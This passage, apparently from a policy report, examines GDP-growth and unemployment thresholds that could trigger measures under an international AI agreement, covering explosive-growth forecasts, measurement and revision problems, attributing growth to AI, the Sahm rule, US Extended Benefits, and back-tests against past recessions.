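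China's record also weakens the argument that institutions cannot keep up with 10% growth. But China was largely adopting machines and methods that richer countries had already developed and learned to regulate. The United States has no such model to copy, and 10% growth would be new for a leading economy in peacetime. The United States last sustained growth above 10% during the Second World War, when the federal government directed much of industry.

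Some people in AI expect growth that fast or faster. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Dario Amodei predicts 10 to 15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts 30% or more, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicts economies that double every year.

### Explosive growth and its critics

The figure of 30% comes from research on "explosive growth". Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the term for growth in world output above 30% a year and asks whether it could happen by 2100. His case starts from the fact that growth has sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years. In the theory he draws on, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth per person in the leading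 economies has been steady for about 150 years.

AI could restore the loop, because firms can use extra output to build more AI workers. Suppose that doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by about a third. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output, and firms can spend part of the gain on more machines. If AI also improves the technology, each round of growth is faster than the last.

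The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether such an acceleration (he calls it a singularity) is approaching. If machines are replacing people throughout the economy, the share of national income that goes to owners of capital should keep rising, computers and software should become a growing part of all capital, and productivity should grow faster and faster. American data failed most of the tests, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His tests could still help determine whether AI caused the growth that set off a tripwire, since a recovery from a recession may raise growth for a year but will not keep pushing up capital's share of income.

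The economist Daron Acemoglu takes the opposing view, estimating that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total, or about 0.064% a year (reported in Wang and Wong, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*). He multiplies the share of work that AI can profitably take over, a little under 5%, by an average cost saving of 14.4%. The estimate is low because it counts savings on existing work but leaves out any feedback loop in which AI speeds up research. He and Davidson disagree mainly about whether AI can do that.

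*The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, points out that American growth stayed at around 2% a year while electricity, industrial chemistry and computers transformed the material world. Nobody could pick out those revolutions from a chart of growth. This history is an argument against both expecting explosive growth and relying on a growth trigger. If AI follows the same pattern, it could change work and warfare profoundly without ever taking growth above 5%.

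Newer research has not settled the matter. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Acemoglu's forecast of less than 2% extra GDP over ten years with forecasts of 30% growth in a single year. In their model of automation, growth surges more easily than they expected. Wang and Wong built a model in which AI learns from the workers who use it and can then replace them. With realistic figures for the US economy, productivity more than triples while employment falls by 23%, with about half of that fall coming within five years. Under other plausible assumptions, growth continues indefinitely and employment rises slightly. A growth trigger could go off in both cases, which is one reason to watch unemployment as well.

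This wide disagreement makes 10% an attractive threshold. People who agree with Acemoglu should expect growth never to reach it, so they can promise a response they don't expect to have to carry out. For someone who agrees with Davidson, it gives a warning while the economy still takes seven years to double. If the threshold were 30% instead, AI would already have taken over much of the economy by the time growth reached it.

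### Reading a quarterly figure

American growth figures describe a single quarter but appear as yearly rates. If output grows by a fraction q in one quarter, the annualised rate is

(1 + q)⁴ − 1,

which is the growth that would result if the same pace continued for four quarters. Growth of 2.4% in a quarter gives 1.024⁴ − 1 = 0.0995, or about 10%. The 4.3% that the United States reported for the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to growth of 1.1% in the quarter itself, as The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) explains.

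A treaty would have to state the formula for annualizing quarterly growth, because common methods give different results at high rates. One method compounds the quarter's growth over four quarters. Another, which Econbrowser uses for its historical average, multiplies the quarterly change in the natural logarithm of GDP by four. The two hardly differ at 3%, but a quarter that gives 30% by the first method gives only 26% by the second.

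Annualising also magnifies temporary disturbances. Quarterly growth rose from 0.1% at the start of 2025 to 4% in the next quarter, fell to 0.2% by the end of the year and reached 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). A government shutdown caused part of the weakness at the end of 2025, and Axios' *U.S. economy grew 2% in the first quarter* (2026) attributes some of the recovery to the end of the shutdown.

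### Two false alarms from the past

American output fell by about 9% in the second quarter of 2020 as businesses closed during the pandemic, then rose by about 7.5% in the third as they reopened. That rise equals an annualised rate of about 33%, enough to cross even the highest of the three thresholds, although the country was still producing less than before the pandemic.

Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier would have avoided that false alarm but caused another in the second quarter of 2021, when output was about 12% higher than it had been a year earlier, in the worst quarter of the lockdowns. A better rule counts only growth beyond the previous peak. By the middle of 2021 the economy had barely passed its level of late 2019, so this rule would not have set off the trigger.

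Ireland in 2015 is a harder case. In early 2016 its statisticians estimated the previous year's growth at 7.8%, then raised that to 26% a few months later. Multinational companies had moved patents and other assets to their Irish subsidiaries, so the income from those assets counted as Irish output. Employment grew by only a few per cent. A rule about previous peaks would not have helped, because measured output was far above its old peak. Ireland's statistical office later introduced a modified measure of national income that removes much of the distortion.

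The Irish case is worrying because a company can also assign an AI model to a subsidiary abroad. If a large developer moved ownership of its models to a small country, that country's GDP growth could cross a 10% threshold without any new data centres. Negotiators could reduce this problem by measuring the combined output of all signatories, so that a transfer from one to another largely cancels out.

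### First estimates and revisions

Statistical offices publish GDP estimates before they have all the data. In the United States, the second estimate of growth has typically differed from the first by about half a percentage point, up or down, and the figures statisticians settle on years later differ from the first by a little more than one point.

Revisions in 2026 were sometimes larger. In November the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The Rio Times reports that software led the increase in the investment figures, mainly because another agency had revised its software prices. Third-quarter growth would have been below a 4% threshold in October and above it in November. BEA's estimate of second-quarter growth also rose, from 1.5% in *GDP (Second Estimate)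 and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) to 2.2% in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

A one-point revision matters much less with a threshold of 10% than with one of 5%, where one point is half the gap between normal growth and the threshold. An agreement could also wait for the third GDP estimate, which comes out almost three months after the quarter ends. That delay is acceptable if the trigger already requires a year or more of fast growth.

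### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Economists usually divide growth among its causes with a method called growth accounting. It begins with an equation for output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α).

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is hours worked, and α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. A is total factor productivity, meaning how much output an economy gets from a given amount of capital and labour. In growth rates, the equation becomes approximately

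growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L.

In a hypothetical economy, α is 0.4, output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%. Capital contributes 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points of growth and labour 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The remaining 0.8 points are productivity growth, which nobody measures directly. An economist might estimate that AI equipment accounts for one of the four points of capital growth, and so contributes 0.4 points to output growth. If productivity grew by 0.6% a year before AI, the extra 0.2 points may also come from AI, or from something else. AI's contribution is then between 0.4 and 0.6 points, depending on how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which no one can observe.

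One check is whether productivity grows faster in industries that can use AI more. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, groups American industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the trends have been fairly consistent over time. The note suggests that a widening gap could be early evidence of an AI effect, though these industries may differ for other reasons.

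Most published estimates count spending on data centres and leave out productivity. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the other items already include goods made abroad. In an example from ColoradoBiz, an American shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000 adds only about $500 to American GDP. ColoradoBiz also reports that computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of that equipment comes from Asia.

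Suppose companies in a $30 trillion economy invest $300 billion more in data centres than the year before, and spend $200 billion of the increase on imported equipment. Only the remaining $100 billion is domestic production, so the increase adds 0.33 percentage points to GDP growth (100/30,000), rather than the 1.0 point that the full $300 billion would add. If investment stays at the new level the following year, it adds nothing to that year's growth, however large it is.

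The estimates below apply this reasoning in different ways. They come from Knightley's analysis for the bank ING, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026); Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*; Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026); and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

| Estimate | Period | AI's contribution to US growth | Subtracts imports? |
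|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, cited by Knightley | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | No |
| Goldman Sachs, reported by Tom's Hardware | 2025 | "Basically zero" | Yes |
| Joseph Politano, reported by Tom's Hardware | 2025 | 0.2 of 2.2 points (9%) | Yes |
| Soto and colleagues, reported by Axios | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 of 2.1 points (35%) | Yes |
| Knightley, broadest measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 50% of growth | No |
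| Knightley, preferred measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 36% of growth | Yes |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Close to zero, as investment and imports nearly cancel | Yes |

The treatment of imports explains much of the disagreement, but the choice of categories matters too. Knightley's broadest measure includes medical instruments and photocopiers. Soto and colleagues include power facilities, which also serve ordinary factories. Neither measure can separate a server for AI from an office computer, because the national accounts have no separate category for AI. Epoch AI, a research group, extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment to the present and counts only investment above that trend as AI. The extended trend is a reasonable counterfactual for now, but Soto and colleagues warn that such baselines become less reliable as other trends interfere.

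Data revisions also change the answer. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) gives the Federal Reserve economists' estimate for the first quarter as 0.63 of 1.6 points, while Axios gives it as 0.73 of 2.1, probably because they used different versions of the GDP data.

Imports can also make AI's contribution to growth look too small. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, claims that AI investment is holding American growth back because imported equipment took about 1.5 points off it in the third quarter. But the same equipment adds to investment when an American company installs it, so the two effects mostly cancel out. According to the article, firms were also rushing to import before new tariffs in December, which would shift imports between quarters for reasons unrelated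 to AI's progress.

These are all accounting exercises that don't show what growth would have been without AI. Without AI, some of the builders and borrowed money would have gone to other projects. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. But rising technology share prices have also made households richer and more willing to spend. Knightley puts this extra spending at about 0.44% of GDP, while Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites an estimate that gains in wealth produced about half of consumption growth in 2025.

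Knightley's preferred figure of about a third is a sensible estimate of the direct effect of investment, but it would make a poor attribution rule because spending on data centres reflects what investors expect of AI, not what AI has done. According to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*, AI-related capital spending has risen by about 1.2% of GDP since early 2020, compared with 1.5% over a similar period of the 1990s internet boom. A tripwire on computer investment would have gone off in the 1990s, shortly before the boom collapsed.

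### What GDP leaves out

GDP records what people pay, so it can miss even large effects of AI. A student who replaces a paid tutor with a free chatbot may learn as much as before, but GDP falls by the tutor's fee. Knightley reports that only 2 to 3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. GDP also misses much of AI's value to firms at first. A law firm's payments for AI count as a business cost, and GDP rises only when the firm's own output does.

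Falling prices are a larger problem. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the price of a given quality of AI output falls by 94% a year, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much as it did the year before. A company that spends the same amount in both years gets far more AI output, but its spending shows no change. After adjusting for falling prices, they find that American AI production grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025.

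That figure should not go into a treaty, because it relies on test scores to measure quality. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that better scores may not bring an equal increase in economic value. An AI that answers 16 times as many questions for a dollar rarely makes its user 16 times as productive. Still, the gap between 2,000% and the 4.3% in the official accounts shows how much AI activity could expand before setting off a GDP trigger. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in his academic roles.

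GDP can also rise without benefiting most people. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, defines "Ghost GDP" as the growth of output minus the growth of total labour income. It is positive when the gains go to owners of capital instead of workers. The National Memo calculates that total American wages rose by only 0.6% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, when output grew by roughly 2%. The gap is about 1.5 percentage points, though part of it may be due to the two figures using different price indexes. Chen presents his model as a stress test, not a forecast, and one year's gap is weak evidence for it. But the measure would be useful beside a growth threshold, because voters may be more willing to slow a boom that does little for wages.

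### Faster substitutes

Governments could watch the AI industry directly instead of waiting for GDP to rise. Revenue is the simplest indicator, since it shows that customers find AI worth paying for. But outsiders would depend on the companies' own figures, and adding these up counts some dollars more than once, for instance when a developer pays a cloud company that then pays a chip maker. Revenue can also stay flat while use grows if prices fall quickly enough.

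Soto and colleagues list several official series that appear sooner than GDP or in more detail. The US Census Bureau reports data-centre construction every month and surveys businesses about their use of AI every two weeks. The survey does not show how intensively firms use AI, and many of those that use it do so only lightly. Company investment reports can include spending unrelated to AI. Amazon spends more than any other firm, but at the end of 2025 only about a third of its property and equipment consisted of servers and networking gear, and much of the rest serves its delivery business.

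Computing capacity is probably the best substitute. Korinek and McKelvey estimate it from the power that data centres use. They use the power needs of each type of chip to work out how many hours the chips run, then multiply those hours by rental prices. They estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Physical capacity, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, rose from 1.1 million to 10.7 million over the same period. Largely independent data on chip sales support the estimates.

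The end of a recession or a tax arrangement would not push capacity up in this way, so a rise in capacity is much easier to attribute to AI than a rise in GDP. The indicator also changes earlier, because companies build data centres before they use them. However, it measures what AI could do rather than its effects, and a fixed threshold becomes looser every year. Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. A limit equivalent to 10 million chips would therefore allow about three times as much effective training a year later, unless the treaty lowered the limit on a schedule. A limit on electricity would loosen even faster, because newer chips also do more work with the same power.

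Governments could use both kinds of indicator, following the model of the Bangladesh flood scheme. Computing capacity could serve as the early forecast, and governments would have to prepare inspections and share data once it crossed a threshold. Growth of more than 10% beyond the previous peak, sustained for a year across the signatories' combined economies, could then confirm that AI was transforming production and trigger the stronger measures.

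## An unemployment trigger: Anthropic's tiers and the rules governments already use

Politicians would find an unemployment trigger easier to defend than a growth trigger, because few governments would restrain a boom but most act when unemployment rises. In the United States, a law then starts extra payments automatically.

In its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes a series of tripwires that tie policies to the unemployment rate. It chose this rate as the main trigger because people understand it, statisticians measure it regularly and it directly reflects the state of the labour market. The rate is the share of the labour force that has no job. The labour force consists of people who work and people who are available and actively looking for work, so someone who gives up looking is no longer counted.

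The latest US unemployment rate, for November 2026, is 4%, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The US labour force is about 170 million people, so each percentage point is about 1.7 million people.

### Anthropic's three tiers

| Tier | Unemployment rate | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain and keep their staff |
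| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have exhausted them, help for the worst-hit industries, rules on the pace of displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly with new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use, and more public investment in work such as care and teaching |

Anthropic wants governments to start on the first tier now, so it is hardly a tripwire. The investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies, need years to grow before anyone depends on them. Wage insurance would pay displaced workers part of the difference when they take lower-paid jobs.

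The second tier is mostly relief, but Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives that manage how quickly firms displace workers if jobs disappear faster than the economy can adapt. It wants these to apply to every firm, since a firm that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. The same reasoning applies to countries, which is an argument for putting such rules in an international agreement. But these rules would slow employers' use of AI, and a developer could keep training more capable models in the meantime. An alignment agreement would need a different response at the same threshold, such as a limit on training.

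The third threshold could mean unemployment above 14.8%, the highest rate since monthly records began in 1948, or above about 25%, which economists estimate was the peak during the Great Depression. The two readings differ by about ten percentage points, or 17 million people. Anthropic describes this tier as unemployment at levels "never before sustained" in an economy with record output, which might rule out a brief spike like the one that reached 14.8% in April 2020. Anthropic also says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for this tier.

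As a tripwire, the framework has a clear indicator, approximate thresholds and, for the first two tiers, fairly detailed responses. Anthropic writes throughout about disruption that AI causes, but the framework has no rule for deciding whether AI caused a rise in unemployment, and a banking crisis could also push the rate to 10%. Anthropic proposes a small government unit to track AI's effects and flag early signals. This unit could grow into the body that declares when a threshold has been met. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for human work, and says governments should withdraw support as the labour market recovers from a temporary shock. But it gives no figure for deciding when such a shock is over.

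Anthropic wrote the framework with the United States in mind. It hopes the principles will apply everywhere, but accepts that the right policies depend on a country's labour law and on where companies develop the models.

### OpenAI's safety nets and Hall's two points

OpenAI had made a looser proposal two months earlier. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically once disruption from AI exceeded "defined thresholds". The metrics would cover wages as well as unemployment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI urges grid, safety net spending to prepare for AI-driven changes*. The summary gives no figures for the thresholds, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

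Because OpenAI's thresholds refer to AI-driven disruption, officials would have to decide which job losses AI caused. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises OpenAI for tying help to "industry-specific displacement". It compares this with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, whose restrictive eligibility rules left many workers out. The criticism is right for relief, since a laid-off clerk needs money whether software or a recession caused the layoff, but it doesn't apply to limits on AI, which help the clerk only if AI caused it.

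In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Free Systems, May 2026), Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, predicts a real populist backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. He calls the number "obviously arbitrary" but chose it because recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, and a two-point drop would have been enough for Donald Trump to lose the 2024 election. Hall warns that these estimates may not hold if jobs disappear during a boom, because they come mostly from periods when output and employment fell together.

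Hall's second condition depends on what voters believe, and they may be wrong. An ordinary recession would meet both conditions if voters blamed AI for the rise in unemployment. Voters also judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves, so anger could spread well before the national unemployment rate has risen by two points, or among people whose own jobs are safe.

Hall's threshold is therefore a forecast of when governments will come under pressure to act, and is only weak evidence of whether AI is dangerous. The forecast is still useful to negotiators. Hall expects the public to demand bans on data centres and on AI in particular sectors, and thinks politicians will adopt whatever plans are already available. He suggests preparing "self-activating triggers", such as a commitment by AI companies to share profits if measured unemployment reaches a certain level.

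### The Sahm rule

Economists have more experience with triggers that detect recessions. Claudia Sahm, then at the Federal Reserve, devised the best-known one in 2019. As Sahm, in *The Sahm Rule and expertise on recessions*, explains, she meant it to start relief payments automatically. Let uₜ be the unemployment rate in month t. The rule first averages three months to smooth out noise:

mₜ = (uₜ + uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂)/3.

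It then compares this average with the lowest such average of the previous twelve months:

Sₜ = mₜ − min(mₜ₋₁, …, mₜ₋₁₂).

If Sₜ is 0.5 percentage points or more, the rule signals that a recession has begun. The reading for October 2026 was 0.00 (Sahm, *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*).

The Sahm rule's main attraction is speed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* notes that the committee of economists that officially dates American recessions sometimes does so only after they have ended. The Sahm rule usually signals a recession in its first few months. According to Sahm, it did so in every recession since the 1970s and never outside one, but the chart behind that claim ends in December 2023.

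The exception came seven months later, when the rule signalled a recession that did not follow. The rates first published for May, June and July 2024 were 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%, an average of 4.13%. The lowest average of the previous year was 3.6%, so the indicator stood at 0.53. The usual explanation is that the labour force was growing quickly, partly through immigration, and many newcomers were still looking for work. Unemployment rose although employers were not laying off many people. Sahm doubted at the time that a recession had begun.

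The rule can also trigger late. When businesses closed in March 2020, the three-month average barely moved, and the indicator crossed its threshold only when the April figures came out on 8 May. The committee later decided the recession had ended in April. Congress had already passed its main relief law in March.

A half-point threshold would not work for an AI agreement, because it is designed to catch every recession, and negotiators need a trigger that excludes them. Like other rate triggers, the rule also misses slow changes. If AI pushed unemployment up by a steady 0.4 points a year, the rate would double from 4% to 8% in ten years. But each month's average would never be more than 0.4 points above the lowest of the previous twelve, so the rule would never trigger. Looking back over two years instead of one would catch this rise.

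Such a rule must also state which data it uses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revises its seasonally adjusted unemployment rates every January, and Sahm publishes a version of the indicator that uses only the figures available at the time. A treaty should probably use those figures too, or a revision could show years later that governments had acted when the threshold had not been met, or failed to act when it had.

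### Extended Benefits

The closest thing to a working unemployment tripwire is Extended Benefits, an American programme from 1970 that adds weeks of payments for people who have used up their ordinary unemployment insurance. Each state switches it on and off by formula. The compulsory trigger relies on the insured unemployment rate, which the Hawaii Department of Labor defines as the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are eligible claimants. If I is that rate over the past 13 weeks, and I₁ and I₂ are the rates for the same weeks one and two years before, a state must pay 13 extra weeks when

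I ≥ 5% and I ≥ 1.2 × (I₁ + I₂)/2.

The second condition, known as the look-back, prevents a state with permanently high unemployment from paying extended benefits forever. States may add other triggers. According to NELP's *Background Paper on The Federal Extended Benefits* (2015), under one of these a state pays 13 weeks of benefits when its ordinary unemployment rate is at least 6.5% and at least 110% of its level in either of the previous two years. If the rate is at least 8% and meets the same look-back, the state pays 20 weeks.

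Extended Benefits has a release condition, which most proposals for AI lack, and its record shows how hard such a condition is to write. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020), effective 20 December, lists three-month unemployment rates of 7.4% for Arizona and 7.0% for Alaska. Alaska was still paying extended benefits, but Arizona had stopped on 12 December because its insured unemployment rate had fallen to 4.16%. An earlier department notice lists Arkansas as having stopped in October with unemployment at 7.3%.

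The insured unemployment rate can fall even when nobody finds a job, because people who exhaust their ordinary benefits no longer count as claimants. This happens just as they begin to need the extra weeks of benefits. A 1994 study, *Extended Benefit Triggers*, found that triggers based on the ordinary unemployment rate covered substantially more of these people. The insured rate would be an even worse trigger for AI. Graduates who have never held a job usually can't claim benefits, so firms could stop hiring beginners altogether without changing the rate. Most freelance translators and illustrators can't claim either.

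The look-back causes trouble when unemployment rises and stays high. If a state's ordinary rate jumps from 4% to 9% and remains there, it is 225% of the previous year's level in the first year, and still 225% of the level two years before in the second. In the third year it is 100% of both earlier levels, so the payments end even though unemployment has not fallen. States faced this problem after the financial crisis, and in December 2010 Congress temporarily let them look back three years. If AI caused a lasting loss of jobs, the payments would end under a three-year look-back too.

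Anthropic argues that the programme's triggers can go off late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. The company proposes a reformed trigger that would extend benefits automatically and uniformly across the states.

### A back-test on American history

The table shows how often two of the AI thresholds would have been met in the United States since 1973. The first is an unemployment rate of at least 10%, and the second is a rise of two percentage points above the lowest rate of the previous 24 months. Hall gives no time limit for the two-point rise, so the 24 months are an assumption.

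| Period | Unemployment, low to high | Two-point rise? | 10% reached? | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–75 | 4.6% to 9.0% | Yes | No | Oil embargo, higher interest rates |
| 1979–80 | 5.6% to 7.8% | Yes | No | Oil prices, higher interest rates |
| 1981–82 | 7.2% to 10.8% | Yes | Yes | Very high interest rates to end inflation |
| 1990–92 | 5.2% to 7.8% | Yes | No | Tight credit, oil prices |
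| 2000–03 | 3.8% to 6.3% | Yes | No | Collapse of the internet boom |
| 2007–09 | 4.4% to 10.0% | Yes | Yes | Housing and banking crisis |
| 2020 | 3.5% to 14.8% | Yes | Yes | Pandemic closures |
| 2023–25 | 3.4% to 4.5% | No | No | Slower hiring |

Every crossing had causes other than AI. The five recessions between 1948 and 1970 also brought two-point rises, so this trigger would have gone off twelve times in about 79 years, once for each American recession. The 10% trigger would have gone off three times. If such shocks keep arriving at random at the same average rate, the probability of at least one false alarm during an agreement that lasts T years is

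1 − e^(−nT/79),

where n is the number of past crossings. Over ten years that comes to 78% for the two-point rise and 32% for the 10% level. Negotiators who adopted Hall's number without an attribution rule should expect to restrain AI because of an ordinary recession.

A 10% threshold gives fewer false alarms, but it triggers very late. Unemployment reached 10% in September 1982, two months before that recession ended, and in October 2009, four months after the financial crisis recession had ended. In 2020 it reached that level in the recession's last month. Unemployment also falls slowly, so a restriction that began in October 2009 and ended when unemployment returned to 5% would have lasted six years.

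Small differences in wording can also determine whether a trigger is met. The BLS first reported unemployment of 10.2% for October 2009 and later revised this to 10.0%, the highest rate in the revised series for that recession. On the revised figures, a treaty trigger of unemployment "above 10%" would not have been met during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. A trigger requiring a two-point rise within 12 months would have missed 1990–92, when unemployment rose by only 1.7 points in the first year.

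The back-test can measure false alarms but not missed ones, because AI has never yet caused mass unemployment. (Whether it has reduced employment among young workers in some occupations is disputed.) The same 10% threshold can be a sensible trigger for benefits and a bad one for an AI treaty, because the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Longer benefits help in any recession, so extending them by mistake does little harm. A limit on AI would have done nothing for people who lost their jobs because a bank failed in 2008, and it would have hurt the economy when it was least able to bear it.

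A trigger could require output to be growing while unemployment rises, as Anthropic's third tier does. That would exclude the worst months of most recessions, but not the slow recoveries of 1991–92 and 2002–03, when output grew and unemployment kept rising for more than a year.

### What the headline rate hides

In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) writes that the US unemployment rate fell in November 2026 for the wrong reason. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, and the labour force shrank by 178,000. According to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*, the labour force had shrunk by about 1.04 million over the previous year, and the share of adults in it had fallen to 61.8%.

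The unemployment rate can understate a large loss of jobs when people who lose them leave the labour force. Suppose AI eliminates 3.4 million jobs in the United States, which starts with 6.9 million unemployed people in a labour force of 170.5 million.

| What the displaced workers do | Unemployed (millions) | Labour force (millions) | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All look for new work | 10.3 | 170.5 | 6.0% |
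| Half stop looking | 8.6 | 168.8 | 5.1% |
| All stop looking | 6.9 | 167.1 | 4.1% |

The first case meets Hall's two-point condition and the last would pass for a rounding error, although the same number of jobs has gone.

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey described by Free Systems, economists predicted unemployment of only 6% in 2030 and 2050 even with rapid AI progress, but their forecasts for labour force participation in 2050 ranged from roughly 45% to 65%. At the low end, more than a quarter of today's workforce would have left the labour force, yet a 10% unemployment threshold might never be crossed. Dario Amodei has predicted unemployment of 10 to 20% within five years. An agreement triggered only by the unemployment rate depends on his being right about both how many workers are displaced and whether they stay in the labour force.

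AI isn't the only reason people leave the labour force, and it probably has little to do with the recent decline in American participation. Economists point to retirement and tighter immigration, though the BLS figures can't establish the cause. The number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, which is hard to reconcile with large numbers of displaced workers going uncounted. Immigration now distorts the unemployment rate in the opposite direction from 2024, because fewer people compete for work. Some economists quoted by the Los Angeles Times believe the United States could keep unemployment steady while adding almost no jobs.

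Hours and wages can also fall without changing the unemployment rate. If every employer cut working hours by a tenth and dismissed nobody, a tenth of all paid work would disappear and unemployment would remain at 4%. Wages rose by 3% in the year to November, and Rainey puts inflation at 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier. About 4.5 million people worked part-time because they couldn't get full-time work or their employer had cut their hours, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs*, and that number was falling.

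Graduates are a harder case because those who search for a first job count as unemployed, those who settle for work in a café count as employed, and those who stay at university to wait for better times usually count as neither. Even a clear change in their unemployment rate may have causes other than AI. Recent American graduates used to have lower unemployment than workers in general and now have slightly higher, but Hall notes that their rate overtook the general rate in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

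A broader measure captures more of this but changes what a threshold means. Adding the 5.5 million Americans who want a job but aren't in the labour force raises the November rate from 4.0% to 7.0%. Also adding the 4.5 million involuntary part-timers raises it to 9.6%. That is almost at Anthropic's second tier, in a month when one analyst called the labour market "awesomely strong". The official broad measure is lower because it leaves out people who haven't looked for work in the past year.

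Anthropic recommends watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income alongside unemployment, but sets no thresholds for them. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a good addition. It falls when workers are displaced, whether they keep looking for work or give up, and it leaves out most students and pensioners, so an ageing population hardly affects it. It would still miss graduates under 25 and cuts in hours.

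### Why one national rate makes a poor international trigger

Countries count the unemployed differently. Canada includes some people who look for work only by reading job advertisements, while the United States leaves them out. Germany publishes one rate based on registration at employment offices, which was about 6% in 2025, and another based on the international survey definition, which was below 4%. In poorer countries the rate may be low because people can't afford to be without work, and a street vendor who sells a few phone cards a day counts as employed. Anthropic cites an International Labour Organization estimate that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection.

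A common survey definition would deal with some of this, and measuring each country's rise from its own recent low would deal with more. Neither would stop a government from influencing the figures. China's old official rate, which counted people who registered as unemployed in cities, stayed between 3.9% and 4.3% from 2002 to 2017, including during the global financial crisis. China now publishes a monthly survey, but after unemployment among young city dwellers reached 21.3% in June 2023, the statistics office suspended that series for months, then replaced it with one that excluded students and began at 14.9%.

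The United States has also given other governments reason to worry about its jobs data. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the BLS after a weak jobs report, accusing her without evidence of rigging the numbers. Because of that autumn's government shutdown, there was no unemployment rate for October, the first gap since 1948. A treaty needs a rule for missing months, or a government could avoid setting off the trigger by not running the survey.

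A government can also lower the unemployment rate without tampering with the statistics, by moving unemployed people into training schemes, early retirement or disability benefits. Some of these measures help the people concerned, which makes it hard for other signatories to object.

The last problem is that job losses may occur far from the companies that cause them. The Philippines has about 1.8 million people in call centres and other outsourced office work, out of a labour force of roughly 50 million. If AI replaced all of them and they kept looking for work, Philippine unemployment would rise by more than three and a half points. American unemployment might not change, in which case a trigger based on the American rate would place no obligation on the United States, where the leading AI companies are. Combining the signatories' figures helps with a growth trigger but would make this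 problem worse, because those 1.8 million people are less than 0.2% of the combined labour force of the United States, China and the Philippines.

An agreement could instead let a sharp rise in any signatory's unemployment trigger a joint inquiry into its causes. The Philippines would then have a way to bring its losses before the countries that build AI, and a recession in one country would commit the others only to an investigation.

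## Telling AI job losses from other shocks: the studies of young workers

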